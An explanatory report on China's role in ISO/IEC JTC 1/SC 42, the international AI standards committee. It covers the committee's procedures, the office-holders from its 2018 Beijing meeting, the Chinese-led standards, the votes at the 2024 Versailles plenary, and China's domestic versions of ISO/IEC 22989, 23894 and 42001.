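# China's participation in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards

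## How SC 42 works, and who got which posts at its first meeting in Beijing

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes international standards for artificial intelligence. It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the information technology committee shared by two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standards are voluntary. They may define terms, describe a method, or list requirements for companies.

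The members of SC 42 are countries. Each has one vote and takes part through a single national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States or the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). A "mirror committee" of domestic experts usually works out what position the national body should take. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs China's mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42. This committee is separate from the international SC 42, despite the shared number, and also writes China's national AI standards.

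A resolution at JTC 1's 2017 plenary in Vladivostok created SC 42 and made Wael William Diab its chair, according to the committee's own history (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017. ISO became responsible for administering the committee, and Heather Benko of ANSI became committee manager. In June 2026, ISO's committee page still listed ANSI as the secretariat and Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

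SC 42 has grown since its first meeting, when it had 15 participating members (P-members) and two observers (O-members). ISO's page, as archived in December 2020, listed 31 P-members and 16 O-members. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* announced more than 35 national bodies, including China's, and over 250 experts for the April 2026 plenary.

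### From proposal to published standard

These rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. The edition that took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaced several older rulebooks, including a supplement just for JTC 1, so some details were different when SC 42 first met, but the outline was the same.

P-members must vote on every formal question and can lose their status if they neglect to. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Work on a document begins with a new project ballot, in which P-members decide whether the committee should take on the subject. Under the 2026 rules, committees can shorten this ballot from twelve weeks to eight (ISO, 2026). If the project passes, experts in a working group write a working draft. National bodies nominate these experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity.

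The next stage is a committee draft, on which the national bodies send comments. The working group reviews the comments and revises the text. The text then becomes a draft International Standard, and after that a final draft. Any national body in ISO or IEC may vote on both, even if it does not belong to SC 42. Abstentions do not count. The Directives forbid formal discussion of a text at official meetings while it is out for ballot.

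An Indian proposal for a standard on managing big data analytics took about four years to become a finished standard. SC 42 passed it to a working group for discussion in October 2018 and agreed in April 2019 to launch the new project ballot. By that October the project had approval, a number (ISO/IEC 24668) and an Indian editor, Gautam Banerjee. The IEC announced the finished standard in November 2022. Delays are also common. In 2019 SC 42 planned to publish ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI in organisations, on 22 November 2021, but the published edition is dated 2022. Under the stricter 2026 rules, a project has 36 months to reach approval, and an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

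A full International Standard goes through all of these stages. SC 42 also publishes Technical Specifications, which are provisional, and Technical Reports, which provide information, such as a survey of a field, but set no requirements. The difference matters when counting a country's "standards", because a Technical Report gives companies nothing to comply with.

### What the office-holders can decide

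A convenor chairs a working group. SC 42 appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, with no limit on renewals, and the Directives require them to put aside their national position. They call the meetings, may invite an outside guest to up to two of them, and carry the group's recommendations to the full committee. They cannot start a project or approve a text. They also cannot push a draft through against opposition, because a working group acts by consensus, which in ISO's usage means that the substantial objections have been dealt with. Any influence they have probably comes from running the agenda and judging when an objection has been answered.

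The project editor drafts one document and works in the experts' comments. This gives the editor a real advantage at the start, when everyone else has to argue against existing text. But the editor cannot keep a sentence the group wants removed, and also depends on the committee for the job, since its plenaries appoint and reappoint editors by name. A report on bias in AI systems, for instance, had an American editor in October 2018 and a British one six months later. Since October 2026, new rules have also reduced the editor's role by putting a project leader in charge of each project and making the editor an optional helper who looks after the drafting.

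The committee's chair has no vote and may not serve as a national delegate, but decides how to proceed after comments on a committee draft or a vote on a draft standard. The secretariat prepares agendas, circulates drafts, and can propose cancelling a project that is far behind schedule. It also nominates the chair, whom the parent committee must approve by a two-thirds majority. Like the convenors, the chair and secretariat must be neutral, but national bodies still compete for these posts. If two want the same secretariat, the technical management board, which oversees ISO's technical work, decides between them.

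Countries rarely disagree openly at plenaries. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), SC 42's record of its October 2024 meeting, lists 34 numbered resolutions and notes that all passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. Disagreement between countries is easier to see in the ballots on particular documents.

### The plenary of 18–20 April 2018

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing over three days in April 2018. Natalia Cassagnes, speaking for Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, reported the outcome to a Luxembourg audience on 29 May. According to ILNAS's *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), 87 delegates from 17 countries attended, from large and small companies, research organisations and national standards bodies. They passed 13 resolutions.

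The first of these brought existing work into the new committee. JTC 1 already had a working group on big data, and the Vladivostok plenary had resolved to move the group's programme to SC 42. SC 42 agreed to this in Beijing, with immediate effect, and the old group disbanded. SC 42 therefore had big data standards in progress before it began drafting any on AI.

In the second resolution, the delegates asked ISO's technical management board to stop excluding "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. They conceded that the phrase was very broad and that parts of it might fall outside JTC 1's scope. They attached a supporting paper, which noted that JTC 1 already dealt with privacy, accessibility and the sustainability of data centres. It suggested that SC 42 might take up topics such as algorithmic bias, human safety in the design of algorithms, and eavesdropping by AI systems. The board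 had not yet answered at the end of May, but by October 2018 SC 42 was assigning societal concerns to its working groups, so the request evidently succeeded.

The meeting also set up one working group, to write foundational standards, and three study groups. A study group investigates a subject and reports back but does not write standards. The posts went as follows.

| Post | Holder | Country |
|---|---|---|
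| Convenor, working group 1 (foundational standards) | Paul Cotton | Canada |
| Convenor, study group 1 (computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems) | Tangli Liu | China |
| Convenor, study group 2 (trustworthiness) | David Filip | Ireland |
| Convenor, study group 3 (use cases and applications) | Fumihiro Maruyama | Japan |
| Editor, ISO/IEC 22989 (concepts and terminology) | Wei Wei | Germany |
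| Editor, ISO/IEC 23053 (framework for machine learning systems) | Milan Patel | United Kingdom |

Arnault Ioualalen of France took a smaller post, as special editor for a report on robustness within the trustworthiness group. Each of the three study groups also had a secretary from the same country as its convenor, so study group 1 had two Chinese officers, Liu and Qun Zhang.

### Why China wanted to be there early

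CESI had explained the thinking three months before the meeting, in a white paper on AI standardisation that it compiled under SAC's guidance. CESI (2018) argued that standards work on AI was in its infancy everywhere, so China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line" and there was a "window of opportunity". A country that moved fast could seize the "commanding heights" of standards innovation, but it might lose the chance if it hesitated. CESI stated openly that it wanted to use standards to promote China's own AI technology and industry. It also criticised the existing Chinese efforts as scattered and said they did not form a system.

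China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 aimed for leadership in a range of AI fields by 2030. Its nearer goals included a first set of AI technology standards by 2020. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) counts 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan, almost as many as the 26 for "policy".

These three analysts of Chinese technology policy, writing for the American think tank New America on 20 June 2018, add motives that the white paper's preface does not emphasise. A company whose patents are included in a standard can collect royalties from everyone who builds to it. Tests for service robots or face recognition may prevent accidents that would turn the public against a technology. Chinese officials had also long resented their country's absence when others set the rules of the global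 internet. They wanted *huayuquan*, the "right to speak". Ding and colleagues quote a Chinese article on the Beijing plenary, which said that CESI had organised a delegation and submitted proposals to win a convenor's post for China and so strengthen that right.

These reasons for wanting to write AI standards probably also explain why China hosted the meeting, but Ding and colleagues suggest another reason. People familiar with the process told them that the contest for SC 42's secretariat had been fierce. ANSI won, and their paper describes the choice of Beijing as "a consolation of sorts to China". On that account, hosting the meeting partly compensated China for losing the secretariat, which has much more day-to-day influence.

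### Was it a strong position?

Ding and colleagues called the meeting "a major win" for the people who wrote the 2017 plan and for China's standards bodies, which would "now play a leading role" in international AI standards. They worried that if SC 42 took up ethical issues such as bias and transparency, China's "strong initial role" could let Chinese actors shape social norms as well as technical details, at the expense of the independent civil society groups that took part in the debate in North America and Europe.

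CESI's vice president, Sun Wenlong, led a large delegation that included Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and several leading universities, and presented the white paper to the meeting. Chinese representatives made proposals on how to represent and compress neural networks and on knowledge maps. A Chinese expert became a convenor. The article identifies the expert as the CESI official Liu Yuli, but ILNAS and SC 42's own list of past officers name Tangli Liu. Diab, the chair, was then a senior director at Huawei, which the article counts as a second consolation to China.

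The table supports much less than "a leading role". China got one of the four convenorships and neither of the two editorships. Each of the six posts went to a different country, so China got as many as Ireland and more than most of the 17 countries at the meeting.

Ding and colleagues write that the meeting established four working groups, but three of them, including China's, were study groups. Only the Canadian-led group had approved projects, so it was the only one drafting standards. Its two projects, on terminology and machine learning, were basic ones that later documents could be expected to build on. Germany's editor was still in charge of the terminology standard in October 2020.

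Diab's post is harder to assign to a country. Diab's employer, Huawei, is a Chinese company, and an employer can matter. But SC 42 lists Diab under the United States and ANSI, and a chair has no vote. Because countries do the voting in SC 42, it seems better to count influence by national body than by company, which makes the chair American. This may miss some of the influence a large firm can have through its staff.

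The allocation of posts suggests that China did not gain the influence over ethics that Ding and colleagues feared. The trustworthiness group, under Filip of Ireland, got the study of bias, transparency and explainability. China's group had a more technical brief, covering machine learning algorithms and reasoning methods, specialised systems such as computer vision, and industry practice. When SC 42 took up societal concerns later in 2018, it gave them to the groups with Irish and Japanese convenors, and the report on ethics that it approved in April 2019 had a Swedish editor. Ding and colleagues had said only that Chinese actors *could* gain this influence, and nobody could have known the outcome two months after the first meeting, but the posts were already public and were a weak basis for the prediction.

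China's study group was allowed to develop proposals for new projects. This was useful because whoever drafts a proposal has an early advantage in setting its scope and perhaps in getting the editorship, as the Indian example suggests. But all three study groups had the same clause in their terms of reference, according to ILNAS, and a country did not need a convenor to make a proposal. At the next plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, the committee had two Chinese proposals on big data to consider, and one each from India, Germany and Canada. The Canadian proposal went to China's study group for discussion.

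The other two study groups also advanced faster than study group 1. In Sunnyvale, SC 42 turned both into working groups and gave them a total of four new projects, with two American editors, one French and one Japanese. Study group 1 became working group 5 six months later, in April 2019, with Liu as convenor. It also received its first project, a Technical Report on computational methods with a Chinese editor, Wanzhong Ma.

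## The standards that Chinese experts have led

Wanzhong Ma's report on computational methods came out in 2021 as ISO/IEC TR 24372. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents, including that one, and were leading five more. China's mirror committee gave these figures at a meeting that month, and *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (SESEC, 2025) lists the documents. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project that follows Chinese standards work, funded by the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and Europe's three standards organisations.

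| Document | Subject | Kind | Working group | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24372 | Computational approaches for AI systems | Technical Report | 5 | Published 2021 |
| TS 4213 | Measuring how well machine learning models classify | Technical Specification | 5 | Published 2022 |
| 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International Standard | 5 (probably) | Published 2024 |
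| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification | 3 (probably) | Published 2024 |
| 5259-4 | Process for ensuring data quality | International Standard | 2 | Published 2024 |
| TR 17903 | Machine learning computing devices | Technical Report | 5 (probably) | Published 2024 |
| 25623 | Describing machine learning models | International Standard | 2 | In development |
| TS 25568 | Risks in generative AI | Technical Specification | 3 | In development |
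| 4213 (revision) | Measuring performance on four kinds of AI task | International Standard | 5 | In development |
| TS 42112 | Training models efficiently | Technical Specification | 5 | In development |
| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International Standard | 5 | In development |

SESEC does not define "led", but SC 42's records list Chinese editors for four of the eleven standards. Ma edited TR 24372 and was nominated to edit 25623, and SC 42's October 2024 resolutions list Ruiqi Li as editor of 5392 and Xiaoqi Cao as editor of TS 8200. The evidence for the other seven is the Chinese account, which is probably right because any member of SC 42 could check it.

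### Computation, data and measurement

Most of these documents are about how to build AI systems, supply them with data or measure their performance. TR 24372 surveys the main algorithms and their computing requirements. TR 17903 covers the hardware. It clarifies the terms for machine learning computing devices and surveys how people set their characteristics, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024).

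TS 4213 gives methods for measuring how well a model classifies things, such as how often it correctly sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased. The revision extends this to predicting quantities, grouping similar items and making recommendations. It would also turn the provisional specification into a full International Standard.

Knowledge engineering, the subject of 5392, means putting human knowledge into a form that a machine can use, such as a database of facts and the links between them. The standard sets out the roles, activities and components involved. The new 25872-1 applies a related idea to models that have already learned from large amounts of data. Working group 5 plans a series on this, according to *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). Organisations can follow the process in 5259-4 to check and improve their training data, including the labels that people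 attach to it.

These subjects match China's priorities at home. *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (SESEC, 2023) explains that the mirror committee was prioritizing making AI software and hardware work together because China was promoting its own chips, servers and software frameworks. Data was another concern, and at the December 2025 meeting Yang Lei of CESI described high-quality Chinese training data as relatively scarce.

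Chinese-led projects have moved modestly towards documents with more weight. At the end of 2023, SESEC counted six such projects, two of which were finished. The other four were published in 2024. Two of these six documents are Technical Reports, which set no requirements. None of the five documents in development is a Technical Report, and three would be full International Standards. By September 2025, the committee as a whole had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

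The list gives only limited support to SESEC's description of the Chinese work as "proactively defining the global norms" for the responsible adoption of AI. Seven of the eleven documents belong to working group 5, on computation, and two to working group 2, on data. Only TS 8200 and TS 25568 fall under trustworthiness, and TS 25568 is unfinished.

### TS 8200: keeping AI systems under control

TS 8200 is therefore the main exception among the six published documents. An AI system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in what it is doing. The specification gives a framework for designing systems with this property. It covers what a controller needs to observe about the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it. It also covers ways to test all this.

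These details matter when, for example, a driverless car needs its passenger to take the wheel. The passenger has to know what the car is doing and needs several seconds to take over. The car also needs something safe to do, such as slowing down, in case the passenger is asleep.

TS 8200 is the published Chinese-led document closest to Ding and colleagues' concern about China shaping social norms. But it treats control mainly as an engineering problem and does not settle the more political question of who should have the authority to override a system. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the general aim is not distinctively Chinese. TS 8200 shows that a Chinese editor can lead work on AI safety in SC 42, but it is weak evidence that China has used such work to spread values that other members reject.

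### Two working groups with Chinese convenors

China has held the convenorship of working group 5 since the group began in 2019. Ning Sun had replaced Tangli Liu as convenor by October 2024 and still held the post in September 2025. The group's secretary is also Chinese, according to SESEC. The group's business plan for the next year mostly covers projects already under way, including the three Chinese-led ones. The plan also lists a "potential AGI related topic" for five years ahead and beyond. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

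Chinese experts gained the convenorship of working group 2 more recently. This group took over the big data programme that SC 42 inherited in 2018, and it had American convenors for years. Diab (2019), a set of slides by SC 42's chair, names Wo Chang as convenor, and the business plan of 22 September 2025 names David Boyd. Chinese experts had taken the post by early November, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Data 2nd Standards Week in 2025*. CESI's *National Technical Committee 609 on Data of Standardization Administration of China* (2025), a presentation from the same month, describes the appointment as recent, so the change was probably made public between late September and early November.

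None of these reports names the new convenor, and they can't be checked against ISO's committee page because it does not list convenors. The evidence for working group 2 comes from Chinese statements and SESEC's reports of them. For working group 5, SC 42's list of officers confirms the Chinese convenor up to September 2025.

By these accounts, China held two of the five working group convenorships in December 2025. Ireland held the two for foundational standards and trustworthiness, and Japan held the fifth. The United States had none, although it kept the secretariat and the chair. SC 42 also runs six active joint working groups with other committees, on subjects such as health, functional safety and financial services. In September 2025, SC 42's convenors for these groups came from the United Kingdom, Japan, Italy, France, Switzerland and Ireland, with none from China.

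Another Chinese committee, SAC/TC609, covers the same field as working group 2. China set it up in October 2024 to write national data standards. The National Data Administration oversees it, and CESI runs its secretariat. Both TC609 and the mirror committee list 5259-4 and 25623 among their international work, and both report the new working group 2 convenorship as their experts' achievement, so adding up their lists would count these items twice.

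The number of registered experts may also overstate how many are active. In July 2025, China's mirror committee had 106 of the more than 800 experts registered with SC 42, according to *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (SESEC, 2025). In December 2023, the mirror committee planned to remove 42 of its 85 registered experts because they were inactive, and it recruited 23 in 2024. If it did remove the 42, it must have added about 40 more experts in the first half of 2025. Otherwise, many of the inactive experts may still be registered.

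### The votes at Versailles in October 2024

Chinese experts can lead a project only if other countries agree to start it. At its plenary in Versailles, SC 42 considered a proposal for a machine learning model description framework, which would specify the documentation that organisations need to manage and use a model throughout its life. Working group 2 had recommended the proposal, with China's Ma as editor.

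The plenary decided only whether to send the proposal to a new project ballot. It made this decision for six proposals that week, and the resolutions list which countries objected or abstained.

| Proposal | Proposed editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
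| Removing identifying details from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

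China's proposal drew two objections, the same number as Korea's and fewer than two of India's three. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six proposals, and the United States opposed all three of India's. This looks more like reluctance to take on new work than hostility to China. SC 42 had reason to be reluctant, because its business plan lists balancing new projects with finishing existing ones as a challenge for 2024.

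The abstentions were less favourable to China, whose proposal drew seven when no other drew more than four. Brazil's means little, because Brazil abstained on all six proposals. Australia, Austria and Luxembourg also withheld support from at least one Indian proposal, but France, Korea and Sweden abstained only on China's.

The record gives no reasons for the votes, and there may have been technical ones. At the same plenary, SC 42 registered a Korean-edited report on data profiles for the same working group. That report's scope also included descriptions of machine learning models, so Korea may have worried about overlap. France objected to the Korean report, so it may have had doubts about this kind of document regardless of who wrote it. A country may also abstain because it has no view. China's proposal received less support than the others, but the vote doesn't show that this was because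 it came from China.

It also shows that a convenor can do little for their own country. Boyd, an American, convened the group that recommended the Chinese proposal, but the American delegation still objected to it.

The new project ballot opened on 20 November 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *Machine learning (ML) model description framework*. The proposal passed and became project 25623 on 29 April 2025, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. Other proposals also went ahead despite the objections at Versailles. SC 42's business plan lists model description among its new areas of work, along with human-machine teaming and the quality of generative AI output. The proposal on generative AI output had drawn four objections, the most of any that week.

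### TS 25568 and its Chinese counterpart

The other Chinese-led project that directly concerns safety is TS 25568, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Its scope covers where risks come from, who faces them, and how to analyse, treat and control them at each stage of a system's life. The project is in working group 3, where its Chinese editor works under an Irish convenor.

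TS 25568 was not among the six proposals at Versailles, but its new project ballot opened less than three weeks later, on 30 October 2024, according to Genorma's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. Its proposer may have submitted it directly to the committee's secretariat, which is also allowed. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025.

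TS 25568 reached the committee draft stage on 8 May 2026, according to ISS's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. ISO's catalogue lists 25623 as an approved project, which is one stage earlier.

Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud computing business, contribute to TS 25568 and are the main drafters of a proposed Chinese national standard on the same subject. SESEC watched the mirror committee's trustworthiness group discuss the proposal in December 2025. The proposal was based on the framework of TS 25568, but an Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the technical details of TS 25568 were unlikely to be directly applicable in China and that the drafters would adapt them.

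A country can adopt an international standard word for word or with modifications. The expert expected the Chinese document to differ too much from the international version to count as either. Most of the Chinese experts still welcomed the proposal. Many wanted to publish the Chinese document urgently, even before the international version, to give China an early framework for regulating generative AI and a first-mover advantage.

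The international draft of TS 25568 came first and gave the national one its structure, which complicates the idea that China leads international standards in order to export its domestic rules. However, the same people were working on both drafts, so the framework may have been largely theirs already. The mirror committee's plans in July 2025 did include turning Chinese standards into international ones. Leading the TS 25568 project has not committed China to using its text at home, so foreign companies in China could end up with a familiar framework but different detailed rules.

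For Chinese companies expanding abroad, taking part in SC 42 is partly a way to keep up with rules they will have to follow anyway. In April 2026 CESI brought together more than 30 senior figures and experts, including some from Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime, to discuss international AI standards. Huawei reported on progress in SC 42. According to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (SESEC, 2026), participants concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. They also heard that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad were struggling to align with international standards and adapt to foreign rules.

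### The target of 20 international standards

In 2024, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines that call for China, by 2026, to take part in developing at least 20 international AI standards and to publish at least 50 national and sector standards.

The international target is easier to reach than it may sound, because it requires only participation. SC 42 alone had 61 active projects in September 2025, and Chinese experts had places in all five of its working groups. China could reach the target of 20 by sending experts to about a third of those projects, without editing any of them. The eleven Chinese-led documents would take it just over halfway there.

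## China's part in ISO/IEC 22989, 23894 and 42001

The Chinese-led documents are mostly for engineers. A company that wants to show it manages AI responsibly is more likely to use three SC 42 standards that are not on the Chinese-led list. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check. Slides from the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) show all three as parts of one system, along with standards on assessing an AI system's impact and on the bodies that issue certificates.

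### ISO/IEC 22989: concepts and terminology

ISO and IEC published the terminology standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, in July 2022. The first part of the roughly 60-page document defines terms in seven groups, including data, neural networks and trustworthiness. The rest explains the main concepts, such as the stages of an AI system's life from inception to retirement and the roles of the people and organisations involved with it.

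The standard defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This covers spam filters as well as chatbots. Other definitions are narrower than everyday usage. For example, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that test, a driverless taxi that goes where its passengers ask is automated but not autonomous.

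Later documents can use the definitions in 22989 without debating them again, so whoever settles the definitions has some influence over those documents. According to ILNAS, SC 42 told its study group on use cases in April 2018 to describe them in the terms of the unfinished draft. The management system standard, 42001, also takes its vocabulary from 22989. The European edition of 22989 (2023) reproduces the text unchanged, and the standards bodies of 34 countries have to implement it. Japan issued 22989 as a national standard, JIS X 22989, in August 2023.

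Wei Wei, who became editor at the Beijing meeting, worked for IBM Europe and was vice-chair of Germany's AI standards committee by May 2022, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. SC 42 lists Wei under Germany, including when it reappointed Wei in October 2024 to edit an amendment. The October 2024 plenary also told working group 1 to plan a review of the standard before ISO's review in 2027. DIN dates the start of a second amendment to October 2025, so members still have chances to change the text.

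### ISO/IEC 23894: guidance on risk management

Peter Deussen, the editor of the risk guidance, presented it at a workshop shortly before its publication in February 2023. According to *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), the guidance includes all of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and adds considerations specific to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can be good or bad. Product safety standards usually define risk more narrowly, for example as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

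Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. It begins by setting the scope of the risk assessment and deciding how it will measure likelihood and consequences. It then lists what is at stake for the bank, individuals and society, and looks for sources of risk, such as unsuitable training data. After estimating how likely and how serious the outcomes are, it compares the results with its criteria and decides where it needs to act.

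The bank then has seven options. It can drop the project, take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly accept it.

The document contains only advice, with no requirements, and an organisation cannot be certified for following it. It covers risk from the organisation's perspective, which includes harm to individuals, society and the environment.

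Deussen was Microsoft's national standards officer for Germany and co-chaired the German mirror committee. Diab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists Deussen, for Germany, as editor in March 2019, just after the project was approved. The core process comes from ISO 31000, which SC 42 did not write, so an editor from any country would have had limited room to change it.

### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for a management system

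ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems. Clause 8.4 covers impact assessment, in which the organisation works out how its AI systems could affect people and society. Other clauses cover internal audits and reviews by senior management. A certificate therefore shows customers that a company has these processes, but not that a particular product is accurate or safe.

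SC 42 started the project partly to make outside audits and certification possible, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). BSI has offered certification since January 2024 and reported strong interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*. Two further documents support the system, and both have German editors. Deussen is the editor of 42005, which covers impact assessment, and Susanne Kuch is the editor of 42006, which covers certification bodies.

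Marta Janczarski was the editor of 42001. RegHorizon's profile *Marta Janczarski* describes her as a Canadian expert in SC 42 when she was elected editor. By the time the standard was published, she had become Microsoft's national standards officer for Ireland, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. SC 42 has since appointed her convenor of working group 1 for 2025 to 2027, under Ireland.

China held none of the three editorships, whether they are counted by national body or by employer. By national body, they were German, German and Canadian. Counting by employer would make them look more American, because all three editors worked for American companies at some point during these projects.

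### What Chinese experts contributed

No public document records a specific Chinese contribution to the text of any of the three standards. The foreword of 22989 credits SC 42 but names no people or countries. National bodies' comments on drafts are not public.

It is also unclear who proposed the three projects. The terminology project was already approved when SC 42 first met, and neither ILNAS nor Diab names its proposer. Diab's slides do not name one for the risk guidance either. One member can propose a project and another can edit it, so the editor's country does not reliably identify the proposer. For example, the Chinese-led TS 4213 appears to have originated in a Canadian proposal on measuring classification performance, which China's study group was considering in 2019.

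Chinese experts could take part because China was a P-member throughout. China sent a large delegation to the first meeting, so it probably also sent comments on the basic vocabulary. But its right to comment doesn't show which comments the working group accepted.

China's posts on record were in other areas of the committee's work. In March 2019, when the terminology and risk projects were under way, China's only posts outside its own study group were liaison roles with IEEE (an engineers' association that also writes standards) and with committees on smart cities, blockchain and IT security. At the May 2022 workshop, the Canadian convenor and the German and British editors presented the foundational standards, while Lingzhong Meng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-presented TS 4213.

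In December 2025, China's mirror committee listed projects that Chinese experts had led, and the list did not include ISO/IEC 22989, 23894 or 42001. This is the best evidence on China's part in the three standards, because the committee had every reason to claim credit for well-known ones. The list could still omit smaller contributions.

### How China uses the three standards at home

China has a national standard on each of the three subjects, but only one is a direct adoption of the ISO/IEC standard. The prefix GB/T marks a voluntary national standard.

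| International standard | Editor's country | Chinese standard | Relation to the international text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22989 (terminology) | Germany | GB/T 41867-2022 | Separate text with a nearly identical definition of AI |
| 23894 (risk guidance) | Germany | GB/T 46347-2025 | Borrows the risk process and adds a scoring system |
| 42001 (management system) | Canada, at her election | GB/T 45081-2024 | Equivalent text with a shorter title |

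China issued its version of the management system standard, *GB/T 45081-2024*, on 28 November 2024. In a reseller's draft translation, the foreword describes the text as equivalent to 42001 with minimal editorial changes, and lists only a change to the title. Japan issued its version, JIS Q 42001 (2025), almost nine months later.

A catalogue entry dates the Chinese project, *人工智能 管理体系* (2022) ("Artificial intelligence: management system"), to 30 December 2022, a year before 42001 came out. Chinese officials were probably following the international drafts by then. CESI, Huawei, Ant Group, Alibaba Cloud and the American firm Rockwell Automation helped draft the Chinese edition, but this is not evidence that they worked on the original.

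China published its AI terminology standard, *GB/T 41867-2022*, in October 2022, three months after ISO/IEC 22989. Its foreword does not mention adopting 22989, yet both standards define the discipline of AI as research and development on the mechanisms and applications of AI systems. The dates suggest that the Chinese drafters borrowed this wording from 22989. The wording could also have come from a Chinese comment on an early draft of 22989, but nothing on record shows that.

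The Chinese standard is much shorter, at about ten pages, and has terms for hardware such as AI servers and clusters of AI processors. These terms fit the mirror committee's interest in Chinese chips. The standard's drafters included IBM's Chinese subsidiary alongside Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime. China now uses two AI vocabularies, because GB/T 45081 takes its terms from 22989 rather than GB/T 41867.

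China has departed furthest from the international text in risk management. GB/T 46347, published in October 2025, is a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. SESEC reports that the standard takes guidance from 23894 in describing the risk management process, but is neither an adoption nor a modification of it. GB/T 46347 also draws on China's identical adoption of ISO 31000, the standard on which 23894 is based, and on the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's standards committee for cybersecurity.

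The Chinese drafters turned this advice into a test in which an assessor scores an organisation in six areas (planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review) and places it on a scale from "initial" to "optimization". The standard also lists dangers, including algorithmic discrimination, misuse of deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that suits their existing interests.

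CESI has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC warns that European companies may soon need a good score in practice to do business with state-affiliated or large private Chinese firms, as has happened with other voluntary standards in China. If that happens, Chinese customers could demand a score under GB/T 46347, which the international guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 was not meant to provide. Companies that follow 23894 would already know most of the process.

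The link to SC 42 is weaker still in China's planned maturity model for companies that use AI. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the leaders of this national project, which began in October 2025 and covers strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. It builds on a January 2025 association standard (one issued outside the government's own series) that referred to frameworks in 42001. But the maturity model mainly measures how far a company has got in adopting AI, whereas 42001 is about using it responsibly.

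### Which way the influence runs

For these three standards, the influence that can be documented runs from SC 42 to China, most clearly in China's adoption of 42001. But adoption alone is weak evidence of who shaped a standard, because countries adopt standards whether or not they helped write them. The United States also adopted 42001 unchanged, according to ANSI's webstore, and Germany has to implement the European edition of 22989, which had a German editor. The editorships and China's own list are better evidence of who shaped the texts.

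China has a good reason to adopt 42001 unchanged, because a certificate for a management system is worth more if foreign customers recognise it. A domestic score for risk management doesn't need foreign recognition, and Chinese drafters can fit it to Chinese policy. The plan for TS 25568 similarly keeps the framework but replaces the technical details.

Rewriting also suits a wider aim that Yang Lei of CESI set out at the December 2025 meeting. Yang said that China had long relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, and described a move towards a "closed-loop" AI ecosystem in which Chinese suppliers would provide all of these.

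Participants at CESI's April 2026 symposium said that companies selling abroad struggle to align with international standards. SESEC's account of the event also mentions poor coordination between industry practice and the requirements of technical standards. Officials from the industry and commerce ministries and the market regulator attended the symposium.

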